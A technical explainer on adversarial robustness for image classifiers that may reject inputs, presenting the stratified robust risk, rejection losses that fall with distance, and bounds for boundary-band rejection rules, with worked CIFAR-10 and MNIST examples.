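# Stratified robust risk: classifiers that must get small perturbations right and may reject larger ones

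## Background: adversarial perturbations and the option to reject

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. In photographs, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known about this weakness for more than a decade, and it persists even in networks that sort tiny images into ten classes. One response is to add a reject option, which lets the classifier return "reject" instead of a class when an input looks doubtful. Rejection is usually safer than a mistake, but it has drawbacks, and a classifier that rejects inputs after the slightest change is not much use. A stratified robust risk is an error measure that counts wrong answers as errors for both small and larger perturbations, but counts rejections as errors only for small ones.

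### Classifiers, distances and perturbations

An image classifier takes an image x and computes a probability p(c | x) for each class c on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Most of the numbers below come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, truck and so on). Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that ordinary networks often have a confidence of 95% or more on these photographs, while networks trained to resist attack have 60 to 70% even when they are right.

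Defining a "small" change requires a distance between images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. The most common distance, called the ℓ∞ distance, is the largest change to any one of those numbers. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and set the limit at 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. However, all 3,072 values may change at once, and each may go up or down independently.

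Let x be an image with true class y, and let the radius ε be the largest change the adversary may make. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ, no larger than ε, for which the classifier's answer at x + δ is not y. Undefended networks have essentially no resistance to such perturbations. Salvatore and colleagues worked with one that labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and attacks within 8/255 reduce its accuracy to 0%.

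The usual measure of the damage is the standard robust error. For a classifier f it is

standard robust error = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

where E is the average over inputs and their true classes, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maximum makes the measure strict: a single bad point anywhere within ε turns the whole input into an error. An input can fail because the classifier gets it wrong even when clean, or because the classifier gets the clean version right and some nearby point wrong. Robust accuracy is one minus this error.

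Evaluators can't check every point within ε, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs on which every attack fails. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because someone may later find a better attack. A common test for CIFAR-10 is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under it.

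### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which builds the attack into the training loop. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ no larger than ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The inner maximum is the adversary's search for the perturbation that maximizes the loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images with their true labels.

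No one can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by starting from a random perturbation within the limit and improving it in steps. Each step uses the gradient of the loss to determine whether to raise or lower each colour value to increase the loss. It then moves the value in that direction by a fixed amount, typically 2/255, and cuts any total change larger than 8/255 back to that limit.

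Suppose that a red value is 100 in the clean image and that the perturbation has already added 7. If the loss rises with this value, the next step adds 2, bringing the perturbation to 9. This exceeds the limit of 8, so the projection reduces it to 8 and the red value becomes 108. If a neighbouring value has a perturbation of −3 and a negative gradient, its perturbation moves to −5, which is within the limit, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The word "descent" is confusing because the search increases the loss, which is the same as descending the negative of the loss. Training commonly uses ten such steps per image, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training iteration then requires about nine times as much computation as a normal one.

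Plain adversarial training trains only on perturbed images. TRADES, a variant that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, splits the loss into two parts. The first is the cross-entropy on the clean image, which is low when the network classifies that image correctly. The second is the largest difference the adversary can create between the network's class probabilities on the clean image and on a perturbed copy. This second part doesn't involve the true label, so it measures only stability. It is multiplied by a weight β. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it makes predictions steadier but usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat. Bartoldson and colleagues set β to 5.

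### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 today

Much of the work on rejection was a response to the disappointing results of adversarial training. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the stratified risk, noted that even the best adversarially trained models reached only about 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and presented rejection as one way to overcome this limit.

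That figure has since improved, but not dramatically. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% with a network trained on 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the RobustBench entries in July 2026 and found a top robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, from a model with 93.6% accuracy on clean images (the best undefended classifiers reach 99.5%). The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The best model therefore still fails on roughly one test image in four at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with one in three a few years earlier.

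Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) later reported a higher robust accuracy, 76.63%, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, published in September. Their network uses no adversarial training. It begins each run from a random internal state, so they used a different version of AutoAttack that averages over repeated runs, and the figure is not directly comparable with Bunzel's. Robust accuracy fell to 70.59% when they tested the network on images perturbed to fool an unrelated network. An attack with full access to a model should do at least as well as one aimed at a different model. Here the full-access attack did worse, which suggests that the 76.63% reflects a weakness in that attack. Habibi and colleagues do not treat the figure as a worst case.

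There is also some reason to doubt that 100% robust accuracy is the right target. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of computing power. In a small trial, people shown the images that had fooled the best network levelled off at about the same accuracy. The researchers attribute this to attacks within 8/255 that change a picture so much that its old label no longer fits, which they estimate happens to about 10% of attacked images. If a picture of a horse no longer looks like a horse, rejecting it seems better than requiring the answer "horse".

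### When to reject: Chow's rule

Classifiers that may reject inputs are much older than adversarial examples. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in papers of 1957 and 1970 on automatic recognition. Let a correct answer have loss 0, a wrong answer loss 1, and a rejection loss c, between 0 and 1. If the most probable class has probability p, then answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, the chance of error, and rejecting has loss c whatever the true class is. Rejecting is therefore better whenever 1 − p exceeds c.

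With c = 0.2, for example, the classifier should answer when p is 0.85, since the expected loss of 0.15 is below 0.2, and should reject when p is 0.7. As c falls toward zero, it should answer only when p is close to 1. With ten classes, the most probable class always has a probability of at least 0.1, so the classifier should never reject if the rejection cost is 0.9 or more.

Chow's rule needs the true chance of error, but a network supplies only its confidence, which an attacker can raise. Salvatore and colleagues show how easy this is. They started from an image of random noise, followed the gradient that raises the probability of a chosen class, and stopped once the network gave that class a probability above 90%. They repeated this for every class of CIFAR-10. A confidence threshold will let such images through, so on its own it is a poor defence against an attacker who knows about it.

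An adversary may also want to alter an image slightly so that the classifier rejects it instead of classifying it correctly, if rejection stops a car or fills a human reviewer's queue. Chow's c is the penalty for rejecting naturally occurring inputs. When an adversary picks the inputs, it is no longer obvious which rejections to penalize.

### Two earlier ways of scoring rejection under attack

One option is to keep the standard robust error. The output "reject" is not equal to the true class y, so every rejection within ε counts as an error, just like a misclassification. Under this measure a reject option can never help, because replacing each rejection with a guess adds no errors, and some of the guesses will be right.

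The alternative is not to count the rejection of a perturbed input as an error. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, argued that in many applications a model under attack only has to avoid giving a wrong answer. A diagnostic system can ask for further tests, and a self-driving car can come to a controlled stop or hand over to a person. They defined the natural error as the share of clean inputs that the classifier misclassifies or rejects, and the adversarial error as the share for which some perturbation within ε produces a wrong answer without triggering a rejection. Training minimises the natural error plus λ times the adversarial error, with a large λ for uses where mistakes are grave and abstaining does little harm.

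Rejections of clean inputs must count as errors, because otherwise the problem has a trivial solution. A classifier that rejects everything has an adversarial error of zero, but its natural error is 100%.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, folded the two conditions into one measure, the robust error with detection:

robust error with detection = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of 1{f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is neither y nor "reject"} ]

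An input passes if the classifier labels it correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every point within ε of it. Each input counts once, whereas a misclassified clean input adds to both terms in Laidlaw and Feizi's sum. The robust error with detection equals the standard robust error for a classifier that never rejects, and is the same or lower for any other classifier.

Chen and colleagues use a traffic sign to explain the problem with never counting such rejections as errors. Suppose a car's classifier has to read a "speed limit 60" sign, with ε = 8/255. The two measures treat the classifier's possible responses as follows.

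| Response to the sign | Standard robust error | Robust error with detection |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the clean image | error | error |
| Rejects after a change of 1/255 | error | no error |
| Rejects after a change of 8/255 | error | no error |
| Reads "80" after either change | error | error |

A perturbation of 1/255 is about what slight camera noise might produce, and a decent classifier should still classify the sign correctly. If it rejects, the car may not be able to respond properly, and a person has to step in and adjust the speed. Robust error with detection does not penalize that rejection. At 8/255 the classifier may be unable to tell a 60 from an 80, so handing over to a person is sensible, yet the standard robust error penalizes this as heavily as driving at the wrong speed. The standard measure makes sense where nobody is available to take over, since a rejection may then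 be as bad as a mistake. Forgiving rejections is reasonable where the fallback is one more blood test. For the car, the penalty for a rejection should depend on how far someone has altered the image.

The gap shows up in real classifiers too. Chen and colleagues tested CCAT, a 2020 method that trains a network to be less confident on perturbed inputs and then rejects inputs when confidence falls below a threshold. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.4, it rejected only 1.82% of clean test images and reached 75.50% robust accuracy when rejections of perturbed images did not count as errors. But for 99.30% of the test images, some perturbation no larger than 0.02, a twentieth of the permitted size, could make it reject.

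## Stating the risk: two radii and a cost for rejection

The car's classifier needs an error measure with two distances: the largest change an adversary can make, and the largest change after which a decent classifier should still be able to answer. A stratified robust risk keeps the outer radius ε for wrong answers and adds an inner radius αε for rejections, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

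### The risk R(f, α)

For a classifier f that may return "reject", Chen and colleagues define

R(f, α) = E[ 1{ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within αε of x, or f(x″) is neither y nor "reject" for some x″ within ε of x } ]

Within the inner radius, any output other than the true class is an error, including rejection. Between the two radii, the classifier may output the true class or reject, and only a wrong class is an error. The points x′ and x″ can differ, and an input that fails both conditions counts as one error.

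In the "speed limit 60" example, setting ε = 8/255 and α = 1/4 gives an inner radius of 2/255. A classifier makes an error if it rejects the sign after a change of 1/255, or if it outputs "80" for any change up to 8/255. It makes no error if it outputs "60" for every change up to 2/255 and rejects every larger change up to 8/255.

The definition simplifies. The condition f(x′) ≠ y covers two events, since the classifier may reject x′ or may give it a wrong class. But a wrong class within αε is also a wrong class within ε, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one, so the other half of the definition already counts it. Only the rejections remain:

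R(f, α) = the share of inputs for which f rejects some point within αε, or accepts and misclassifies some point within ε

This form makes the risk practical to measure. An evaluator can run two separate searches, one for a rejected point in the small ball and one for a misclassified point in the large ball, and count the input if either succeeds.

The two older measures are the special cases α = 1 and α = 0. With α = 1, both radii equal ε, so a rejection or a wrong answer anywhere within ε is an error. This is the standard robust error. With α = 0, the inner ball shrinks to the clean input, so a rejection counts as an error only if the classifier rejects the clean input. This is the robust error with detection that Tramèr defined. For a classifier that never rejects, R(f, α) equals the standard robust error for every α.

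The inner ball expands as α grows, so R(f, α) never decreases. Plotting 1 − R(f, α) against α gives the robustness curve, which starts at the robust accuracy with detection at α = 0 and ends at the ordinary robust accuracy at α = 1. The drop from α = 0 to a given α is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts when clean and never misclassifies within ε, but rejects under some perturbation no larger than αε.

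Chen and colleagues proposed a first metric of this kind in a 2021 paper for a workshop on adversarial machine learning at AAAI 2022, an artificial-intelligence conference. Their 2023 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, introduced the general form, in which the cost of rejection varies with distance.

### A cost that falls with distance

In R(f, α), the penalty for rejection drops abruptly at the inner radius, although few applications have such a sharp cutoff. If that radius is 2/255, rejecting a slightly smaller perturbation is penalized as much as a wrong answer, while rejecting a slightly larger one carries no penalty.

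Chow's rule assigns the same fixed cost to every rejection, and *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) still starts from that setting. Chen and colleagues replace the fixed cost with a rejection loss ℓ(r), the cost of rejecting an input at distance r from the clean original. This loss lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is the cost of a wrong answer, and it never increases with r, for the reasons the traffic sign example illustrated.

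They use two families of loss:

step loss: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

ramp loss: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t

The step loss still drops abruptly, but at α₀ε. The ramp loss falls from 1 at the clean input to 0 at ε, and the exponent t sets how quickly. Rejecting an image perturbed by ε/2 gives a loss of 0.5 when t = 1, 0.25 when t = 2 and about 0.06 when t = 4.

The total robust loss is the average damage that an adversary can do when both kinds of failure have a price:

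L(f; ℓ) = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of the loss at x′ ]

The loss at x′ is 1 if the classifier accepts x′ and misclassifies it, ℓ(r) if it rejects x′ at distance r, and 0 if it classifies x′ correctly. For a classifier without a reject option, this is again the standard robust error.

Training on this quantity directly is awkward because the loss changes only in jumps, when an answer changes, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Developers therefore need a smooth substitute. In *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2025) set out to characterise the substitutes that are calibrated, which roughly means that minimising the substitute also minimises the true loss.

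### Recovering the total loss from the curve

A developer often doesn't know how bad a rejection will be for the eventual user, and this may differ between users. Chen and colleagues proved that the values of R(f, α) for α from 0 to 1 are enough to compute the total robust loss, so the developer doesn't have to attack the classifier again for every choice of ℓ.

This is because ℓ never increases with distance, so an adversary who can't cause a wrong answer does best with the nearest point that the classifier rejects. The loss on an input is 1 if some point within ε produces a wrong answer. Otherwise it is ℓ(r), where r is the distance to the nearest rejected point, or 0 if the classifier rejects no point within ε.

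Now let α increase from 0. R(f, α) grows exactly when the inner ball reaches the nearest rejected point of some further input, and that input costs ℓ(αε). Suppose also that ℓ(0) = 1. The inputs already counted in R(f, 0), which the classifier misclassifies somewhere within ε or rejects when clean, then cost 1 each. Adding up gives

L(f; ℓ) = R(f, 0) + ∫₀¹ ℓ(αε) dR(f, α)

If in addition ℓ(ε) = 0, integration by parts turns the integral into −R(f, 0) − ∫₀¹ R(f, α) dℓ(αε). The two R(f, 0) terms cancel:

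L(f; ℓ) = −∫₀¹ R(f, α) dℓ(αε)

The minus sign appears because ℓ falls as α rises. The total loss is a weighted average of R(f, α), where the weight at each α is the amount by which the rejection loss drops there. The weights sum to 1 because ℓ falls from 1 to 0.

The lemma requires ℓ to be non-increasing, with ℓ(0) = 1 and ℓ(ε) = 0. Chen and colleagues also require ℓ to be differentiable almost everywhere, which is true of any non-increasing function. The integral also requires the curve to be right-semicontinuous, a mild continuity condition. When ℓ(ε) is above 0, the longer formula still works. When ℓ(0) is below 1, the longer formula needs an extra term, (ℓ(0) − 1)p, where p is the share of inputs that the classifier rejects when clean and never misclassifies within ε.

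For the step loss, the whole drop happens at α₀, so the total loss is R(f, α₀). That also follows without calculus, since an input costs 1 exactly when the classifier rejects a point within α₀ε or misclassifies one within ε. For the ramp loss, ℓ(αε) = (1 − α)^t, which falls at the rate t(1 − α)^(t−1), so

L(f; ℓ) = t ∫₀¹ R(f, α)(1 − α)^(t−1) dα

With t = 1, this is the unweighted area under the error curve. With t = 2, the weight is 2(1 − α), which is largest at α = 0 and falls to 0 at α = 1.

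The weights also make classifiers easier to compare. If one classifier's robustness curve is at least as high as another's at every α, its total loss is no greater under any non-increasing ℓ with ℓ(0) = 1. Which classifier is better depends on the choice of ℓ only when the curves cross.

### An example with 100 inputs

Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 clean inputs and accepts all of them. The adversary can make it misclassify 10 of them with perturbations of size at most ε. Of the other 90, the classifier first rejects 9 at a distance of 0.3ε and 18 at 0.8ε, and it classifies the remaining 63 correctly at every distance up to ε. The cost of each input is as follows.

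| Inputs | Number | Step, α₀ = 0.1 | Step, α₀ = 0.5 | Ramp, t = 1 | Ramp, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified somewhere within ε | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First rejected at 0.3ε | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| First rejected at 0.8ε | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Always correct | 63 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total robust loss** | 100 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.199 | 0.151 |

The curve gives the same totals. R(f, α) is 0.10 for α below 0.3, 0.19 from 0.3 up to 0.8, and 0.37 from 0.8 onwards. The totals for the two step losses are its values at 0.1 and 0.5. For t = 1, the total is the area under the curve, 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.199. For t = 2, the three intervals have weights 0.51, 0.45 and 0.04, and the weighted sum is 0.151.

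A classifier that never rejects, and that the adversary can fool on 18 of the same inputs, has a total loss of 0.18 whatever the rejection loss. It does worse than the rejecting classifier under the step loss at 0.1 and the ramp with t = 2, but better under the step loss at 0.5 and the ramp with t = 1. The two curves cross at α = 0.3.

In practice nobody measures the whole curve. Chen and colleagues computed ten points, eight at α = 0.3 or below and two at 0.5 and 1, and joined them with straight lines. On the 100-input example, that procedure would give 0.210 for t = 1 instead of 0.199, mostly because it spreads the jump at 0.8 over the interval from 0.5 to 1. That interval carries half the weight of the loss for t = 1, a quarter for t = 2 and a sixteenth for t = 4, so results for small t depend more on interpolation.

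### What α = 0 hides

The risk of CCAT, a confidence-calibrated method, rises sharply at small values of α. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, its robust accuracy with detection is 75.5%, so R(f, 0) is 0.245. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the risk was 0.252 at α = 0.01, 0.994 at α = 0.05 and 1.000 at α = 0.1. The risk at α = 0.05 includes the 99.3% of images with a rejected perturbation within 0.02, plus 0.1 percentage points from wrong answers on larger perturbations.

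The inner radius also changes how CCAT compares with other methods. In the same test, an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold had a risk of 1.000 at every α, because its training covered perturbations only up to 0.3 and the adversary could use 0.4. CCAT's risk was three quarters lower than that at α = 0, but almost as high at an inner radius of 0.02.

A classifier can reject inputs without this collapse. When Chen and colleagues limited the adversary to perturbations of 0.3, the adversarially trained network with its rejection threshold had a risk of 0.084 at α = 0 and 0.085 at α = 0.1. CCAT's risk rose from 0.168 to 1.000 over the same range. The adversarially trained network was already better at α = 0, but only by about 8 points, compared with over 90 under the slightly stricter measure at α = 0.1.

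On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, CCAT's risk rose from 0.723 at α = 0 to 1.000 at α = 0.05. The inner radius at α = 0.05 is 0.4/255, less than half a colour step.

### Choosing the radii and the loss

Because stored colour values are whole numbers, the smallest possible change to a CIFAR-10 image is 1/255. With ε = 8/255, the settings α = 0.05 and α = 0.1 give inner radii of 0.4/255 and 0.8/255, and no stored image except the original lies that close. The attacks could find other inputs within those radii only by using fractional colour values. If the adversary must submit an ordinary image file, both settings are equivalent to α = 0, and α must be at least 1/8 for the inner ball to contain a change of one step. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, by contrast, α = 0.05 allows changes of up to five grey levels out of 255.

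The inner radius should cover changes that occur without an adversary, such as camera noise or compression, and any others that leave the right answer plain. A classifier that rejects inputs with such changes will reject often in daily use. The outer radius depends on what the adversary can do, but the definition of R(f, α) treats the clean input's class y as the right answer everywhere within ε, even if the perturbation has changed what the picture shows. At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, an adversary can raise black pixels to 0.4 and lower white ones to 0.6, leaving a fifth of the original contrast. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that attacks within 8/255 make the original label invalid for about one image in ten.

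Under the standard robust error, a classifier has to give such an image its original label, even though that label no longer fits. Under the stratified risk, it can reject the image if it lies more than αε from the original. So ε can safely be somewhat larger than the distance at which labels start to change, but αε should be well below that distance.

The cost of a rejection depends on what happens next. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, worked this out for systems in which a model abstains whenever a program can't prove that its answer is stable. Let a be the share of inputs on which the model abstains. If a simpler method then supplies the answer, the average usefulness of the system is

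(1 − a) × usefulness of the model + a × usefulness of the fallback

If the fallback takes more time or money instead, the average cost per input is

cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback

A person needs at least a few seconds to classify an image, about a thousand times as long as a model, which takes milliseconds. If the model takes 5 milliseconds and the person takes 5 seconds, sending 1% of inputs to the person raises the average time per input from 5 to 55 milliseconds.

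The rejection loss is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong diagnosis costs a clinic five times as much as a referral to a specialist, the rejection loss is 0.2. *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025) notes that developers can adjust this number to the tolerances of their field. But a referral takes the same amount of a specialist's time whether or not somebody has altered the scan, so this calculation gives no reason for the loss to fall with distance. A constant loss is still non-increasing, so the longer formula covers it. In the 100-input example, a constant loss of 0.2 gives a risk of 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.154.

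Two other arguments support a rejection cost that falls as the perturbation grows. First, small changes are common and large, carefully chosen ones are rare, so rejecting small changes does more harm overall. Second, a rejection close to the clean image is more likely to be avoidable. Both arguments hold for a classifier that faces occasional attacks meant to cause a wrong answer, but they fail when the attacker wants the classifier to reject.

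Lorenz and colleagues describe two such cases. In the first, an app store scans every submission for malware and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. An attacker who makes many submissions look doubtful can exhaust the reviewers, and legitimate updates stop going out. In the second, a sticker makes a traffic sign unreadable to the car's software, which forces every passing driver to take over. These attackers have no reason to stay within αε. Under a step loss with α₀ = 0.1, they can use the full ε, and the rejections they cause add nothing to the measured loss.

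For applications of this kind, α = 1 or a flat cost is a better choice. Reporting R(f, 1) − R(f, 0) separately also helps. This difference is the share of inputs an adversary can push from a correct answer into a rejection but not into a mistake, and it is 27% in the 100-input example. It can understate how many inputs the adversary can get rejected, because the curve doesn't show whether the 10 inputs that can be misclassified could also be rejected. An attacker who only wants to fill the queue might get anywhere from 27 to 37 of the 100 inputs rejected.

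Lorenz and colleagues also showed that an attacker can tamper with a model's training so that the model abstains whenever a chosen pattern appears. In their experiments, this reduced the share of predictions that could be proved stable by up to 95 percentage points. Measuring R(f, α) won't reveal this attack, because an evaluator who doesn't know the pattern will test the model without it.

A more reassuring result comes from *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025), which models a decision-maker facing an agent who can spend resources to change its appearance but not its true nature, such as someone trying to get a malicious program past a filter. If the decision-maker chooses optimally when to abstain, having the option never leaves it worse off, however large the penalty for abstaining, because it can choose never to abstain. The guarantee is for the optimal rule, though, and a threshold on a neural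 network's confidence may be far from optimal.

### Where distance is a poor guide

Both R(f, α) and the total robust loss treat rejecting any two perturbations of the same size as equally acceptable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a rejection loss could depend on the input as well as the distance, but leave that to future research.

The simplification matters because perturbations of the same size can differ in difficulty. Brightening every colour value in a photograph by 8 steps gives a perturbation of exactly 8/255, and a person would hardly notice the difference. A pattern of +8 and −8 computed from the network's gradients has the same size but is far harder for the network to classify correctly. A step loss with α₀ = 0.5 does not penalise a classifier for rejecting the brightened photograph, although the classifier had no good reason to reject it.

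Inputs also differ in how much perturbation they can take. A clearly written 0 remains a 0 after a lot of interference, while a few grey strokes may turn a hurried 4 into a 9. A single inner radius will be too small for the 0 or too large for the 4. Some digits are ambiguous even without perturbation, and a careful person would reject them. Yet with ℓ(0) = 1, rejecting an ambiguous clean digit incurs the same loss as misclassifying it. Chow's rule avoids this because it weighs the chance of error on each input separately, but it doesn't account for an adversary.

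## Working out whether rejection can lower the risk

A developer usually starts with a classifier that always answers, and wants to know whether letting it reject some inputs would lower the risk. Chen and colleagues studied a rule, usable with any such classifier, that rejects an input if a small change to it would change the answer. The rule can reduce R(f, α) when α is small but may increase it when α is close to 1. An extension of an argument by Tramèr gives the most that any rejection rule could achieve.

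### Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary

Let f* be the base classifier, which has no reject option, and let δ be a number between 0 and 1. Here δ is a fraction of the outer radius ε, whereas in adversarial training it stood for a perturbation. The new classifier f_δ rejects x if f* gives a different class to some point within δε of x. Otherwise it gives the same answer as f*. So f_δ rejects inputs in a band of width δε on each side of the decision boundary, where f* changes its answer from one class to another.

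Suppose that ε = 8/255 and δ = 1/4, so the band extends 2/255 on each side. For an image that f* classifies correctly when clean, the effect depends on how far the image is from the boundary.

| Distance from the boundary | Worst outcome for f* | Worst outcome for f_δ |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6/255 | wrong answer | wrong answer |
| 6/255 to 8/255 | wrong answer | rejection, after a change of 4/255 to 6/255 |
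| 8/255 to 10/255 | correct answer | rejection, after a change of 6/255 to 8/255 |
| More than 10/255 | correct answer | correct answer |

The band turns mistakes into rejections for images between 6/255 and 8/255 from the boundary. But the adversary can now force a rejection of images between 8/255 and 10/255 away, which f* always got right. The band doesn't help with images closer than 6/255, because the adversary can push them across it.

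Distance to the boundary also helps identify errors when there is no adversary. *RAT* (2025) uses it as a confidence measure because a classifier should be less confident about inputs near its boundary. The paper reports that this measure detects misclassified inputs better than other common measures on many benchmarks. However, rejecting those inputs does not lower R(f, α), because they are clean.

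The band also follows the shape of the boundary it surrounds. Laidlaw and Feizi tried this kind of rule as a baseline in 2019. On a toy dataset of points in a plane, ordinary adversarial training produced a boundary that wove between the two classes, and adding a band left the boundary just as complicated.

### The bound and its proof

Chen and colleagues proved that, for every α from 0 to 1,

R(f_δ, α) ≤ the standard robust error of f* at radius ε′, where ε′ = max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε)

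The proof shows that every input that counts as an error for f_δ also counts as one for f* when the adversary has radius ε′. It has two cases, one for each kind of error.

In the first case, f_δ rejects some point x′ within αε of the clean input x. By the definition of f_δ, f* gives a different class to some point w within δε of x′. The two classes can't both be the true class y, so f* is wrong on at least one of the two points. Both points are within (α + δ)ε of x, so an adversary with that radius can fool f*.

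In the second case, f_δ accepts and misclassifies some point x″ within ε of x. Since f_δ accepts x″, f* must give the same wrong class to every point within δε of x″. Now consider the point

z = δx + (1 − δ)x″

which lies on the straight line between x and x″. Its distance from x″ is δ times the length of that line, so it is at most δε, and f* therefore gives z the wrong class. Its distance from x is (1 − δ) times the length of the line, so it is at most (1 − δ)ε. An adversary with radius (1 − δ)ε can therefore fool f*.

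With ε = 8/255 and δ = 1/4, a mistake at the full distance of 8/255 puts z 6/255 from the clean image. To get a wrong answer accepted, the adversary must move at least 2/255 further than it would need to fool f* alone.

Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but the proof uses only the fact that two different classes can't both be right. The bound therefore also holds for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

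The proof needs a distance for which points like z exist, such as ℓ∞ or any other distance that comes from a norm. Tramèr had earlier proved the special case with α = 0 and δ = 1/2. He stated it for an arbitrary metric, but his proof uses a point halfway between two others, and under some metrics no such point exists. For example, suppose f* classifies text, the distance is the number of characters changed, and ε = 1. No other text lies within distance 1/2 of a given text, so the rule never rejects anything, and a one-character change that fools f* also fools f_δ. The bound would imply that the error of f_δ under such changes is no higher than that of f* on unaltered text, which is false.

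### How wide the band should be

For a given α, the radius ε′ is smallest when its two terms are equal, at δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. This is the average of the inner and outer radii, and the band is half as wide as the gap between them. The values for ε = 8/255 are as follows, in units of 1/255.

| α | Inner radius | Width of the band, δε | Radius ε′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
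| 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

For the traffic sign classifier with α = 1/4, the stratified risk is at most the standard robust error of f* at 5/255 instead of 8/255. How much this helps depends on how many images f* classifies correctly for every perturbation up to 5/255 but not for every one up to 8/255.

The same bound can extend the outer radius of an existing model. If the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench really has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, adding a band of 4/255 would give at least that accuracy with an inner radius of 4/255 and an outer radius of 12/255.

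But a developer has to choose one δ, and it won't suit every α. Once α reaches 1 − δ, the radius ε′ is at least ε, and f_δ may be worse than f*. Chen and colleagues give an example where one δ works for a wide range of α. Suppose f* makes no errors on clean inputs and every input is more than 3ε/4 from the boundary. With δ = 1/4, f_δ answers correctly after any change up to ε/2 and never gives a wrong answer after a change up to ε. Its risk is 0 for every α up to 1/2, while f* fails on every input between 3ε/4 and ε from the boundary.

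All of this assumes that f_δ can detect exactly which inputs are near the boundary. For a deep network, this requires an intractable search, which developers approximate with projected gradient descent. If the approximate search misses a nearby change of class, f_δ accepts an input it should reject, and the second case of the proof no longer holds.

### How tight the bound is

Chen and colleagues also say that the bound is tight, and support this with an example that has four possible inputs on a number line, where β is a constant below 1/2.

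| Input | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4ε | −1 | (1 − β)/2 |
| −αε/4 | −1 | β/2 |
| αε/4 | +1 | β/2 |
| 4ε | +1 | (1 − β)/2 |

The base classifier outputs −1 to the left of −ε and +1 to the right of it. It misclassifies the input at −αε/4 and gets the other three right, so its standard robust error at ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2 is β/2. No classifier can have a lower stratified risk, because the two middle inputs are αε/2 apart and each lies within the inner radius of the other. Whatever a classifier outputs at αε/4, it makes an error on at least one of these two inputs.

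The two sides of the bound are therefore equal in this example, but that is weak evidence for the formula for ε′. The base classifier misclassifies the point −αε/4 even without a perturbation, and its error stays at β/2 for every radius below (1 + α/4)ε, so the example would fit just as well if the radius in the theorem were 0 or ε.

In a simpler example that does test the radius, two equally likely inputs have opposite labels and are (1 + α)ε apart, and f* changes its answer halfway between them. Its standard robust error is 0 at every radius below (1 + α)ε/2 and 1/2 at exactly that radius. One point between the inputs is αε from the first and ε from the second. A classifier makes an error on the first input unless it gives this point the first label, and makes an error on the second input if it does. Every classifier therefore has a stratified risk of at least 1/2, so the bound would be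 false at any smaller radius.

### Tramèr's reduction

An example with two inputs doesn't rule out a better rejection rule for ordinary data. Tramèr's reduction addresses that possibility for α = 0. It turns any classifier f with a reject option into a classifier g that never rejects. Given an input z, which an adversary may have altered, g works as follows.

1. If f accepts z, g gives the same answer as f.
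2. If f rejects z, g looks for any point within ε/2 of z that f accepts, and gives the answer that f gives there.
3. If there is no such point, g picks a class at random.

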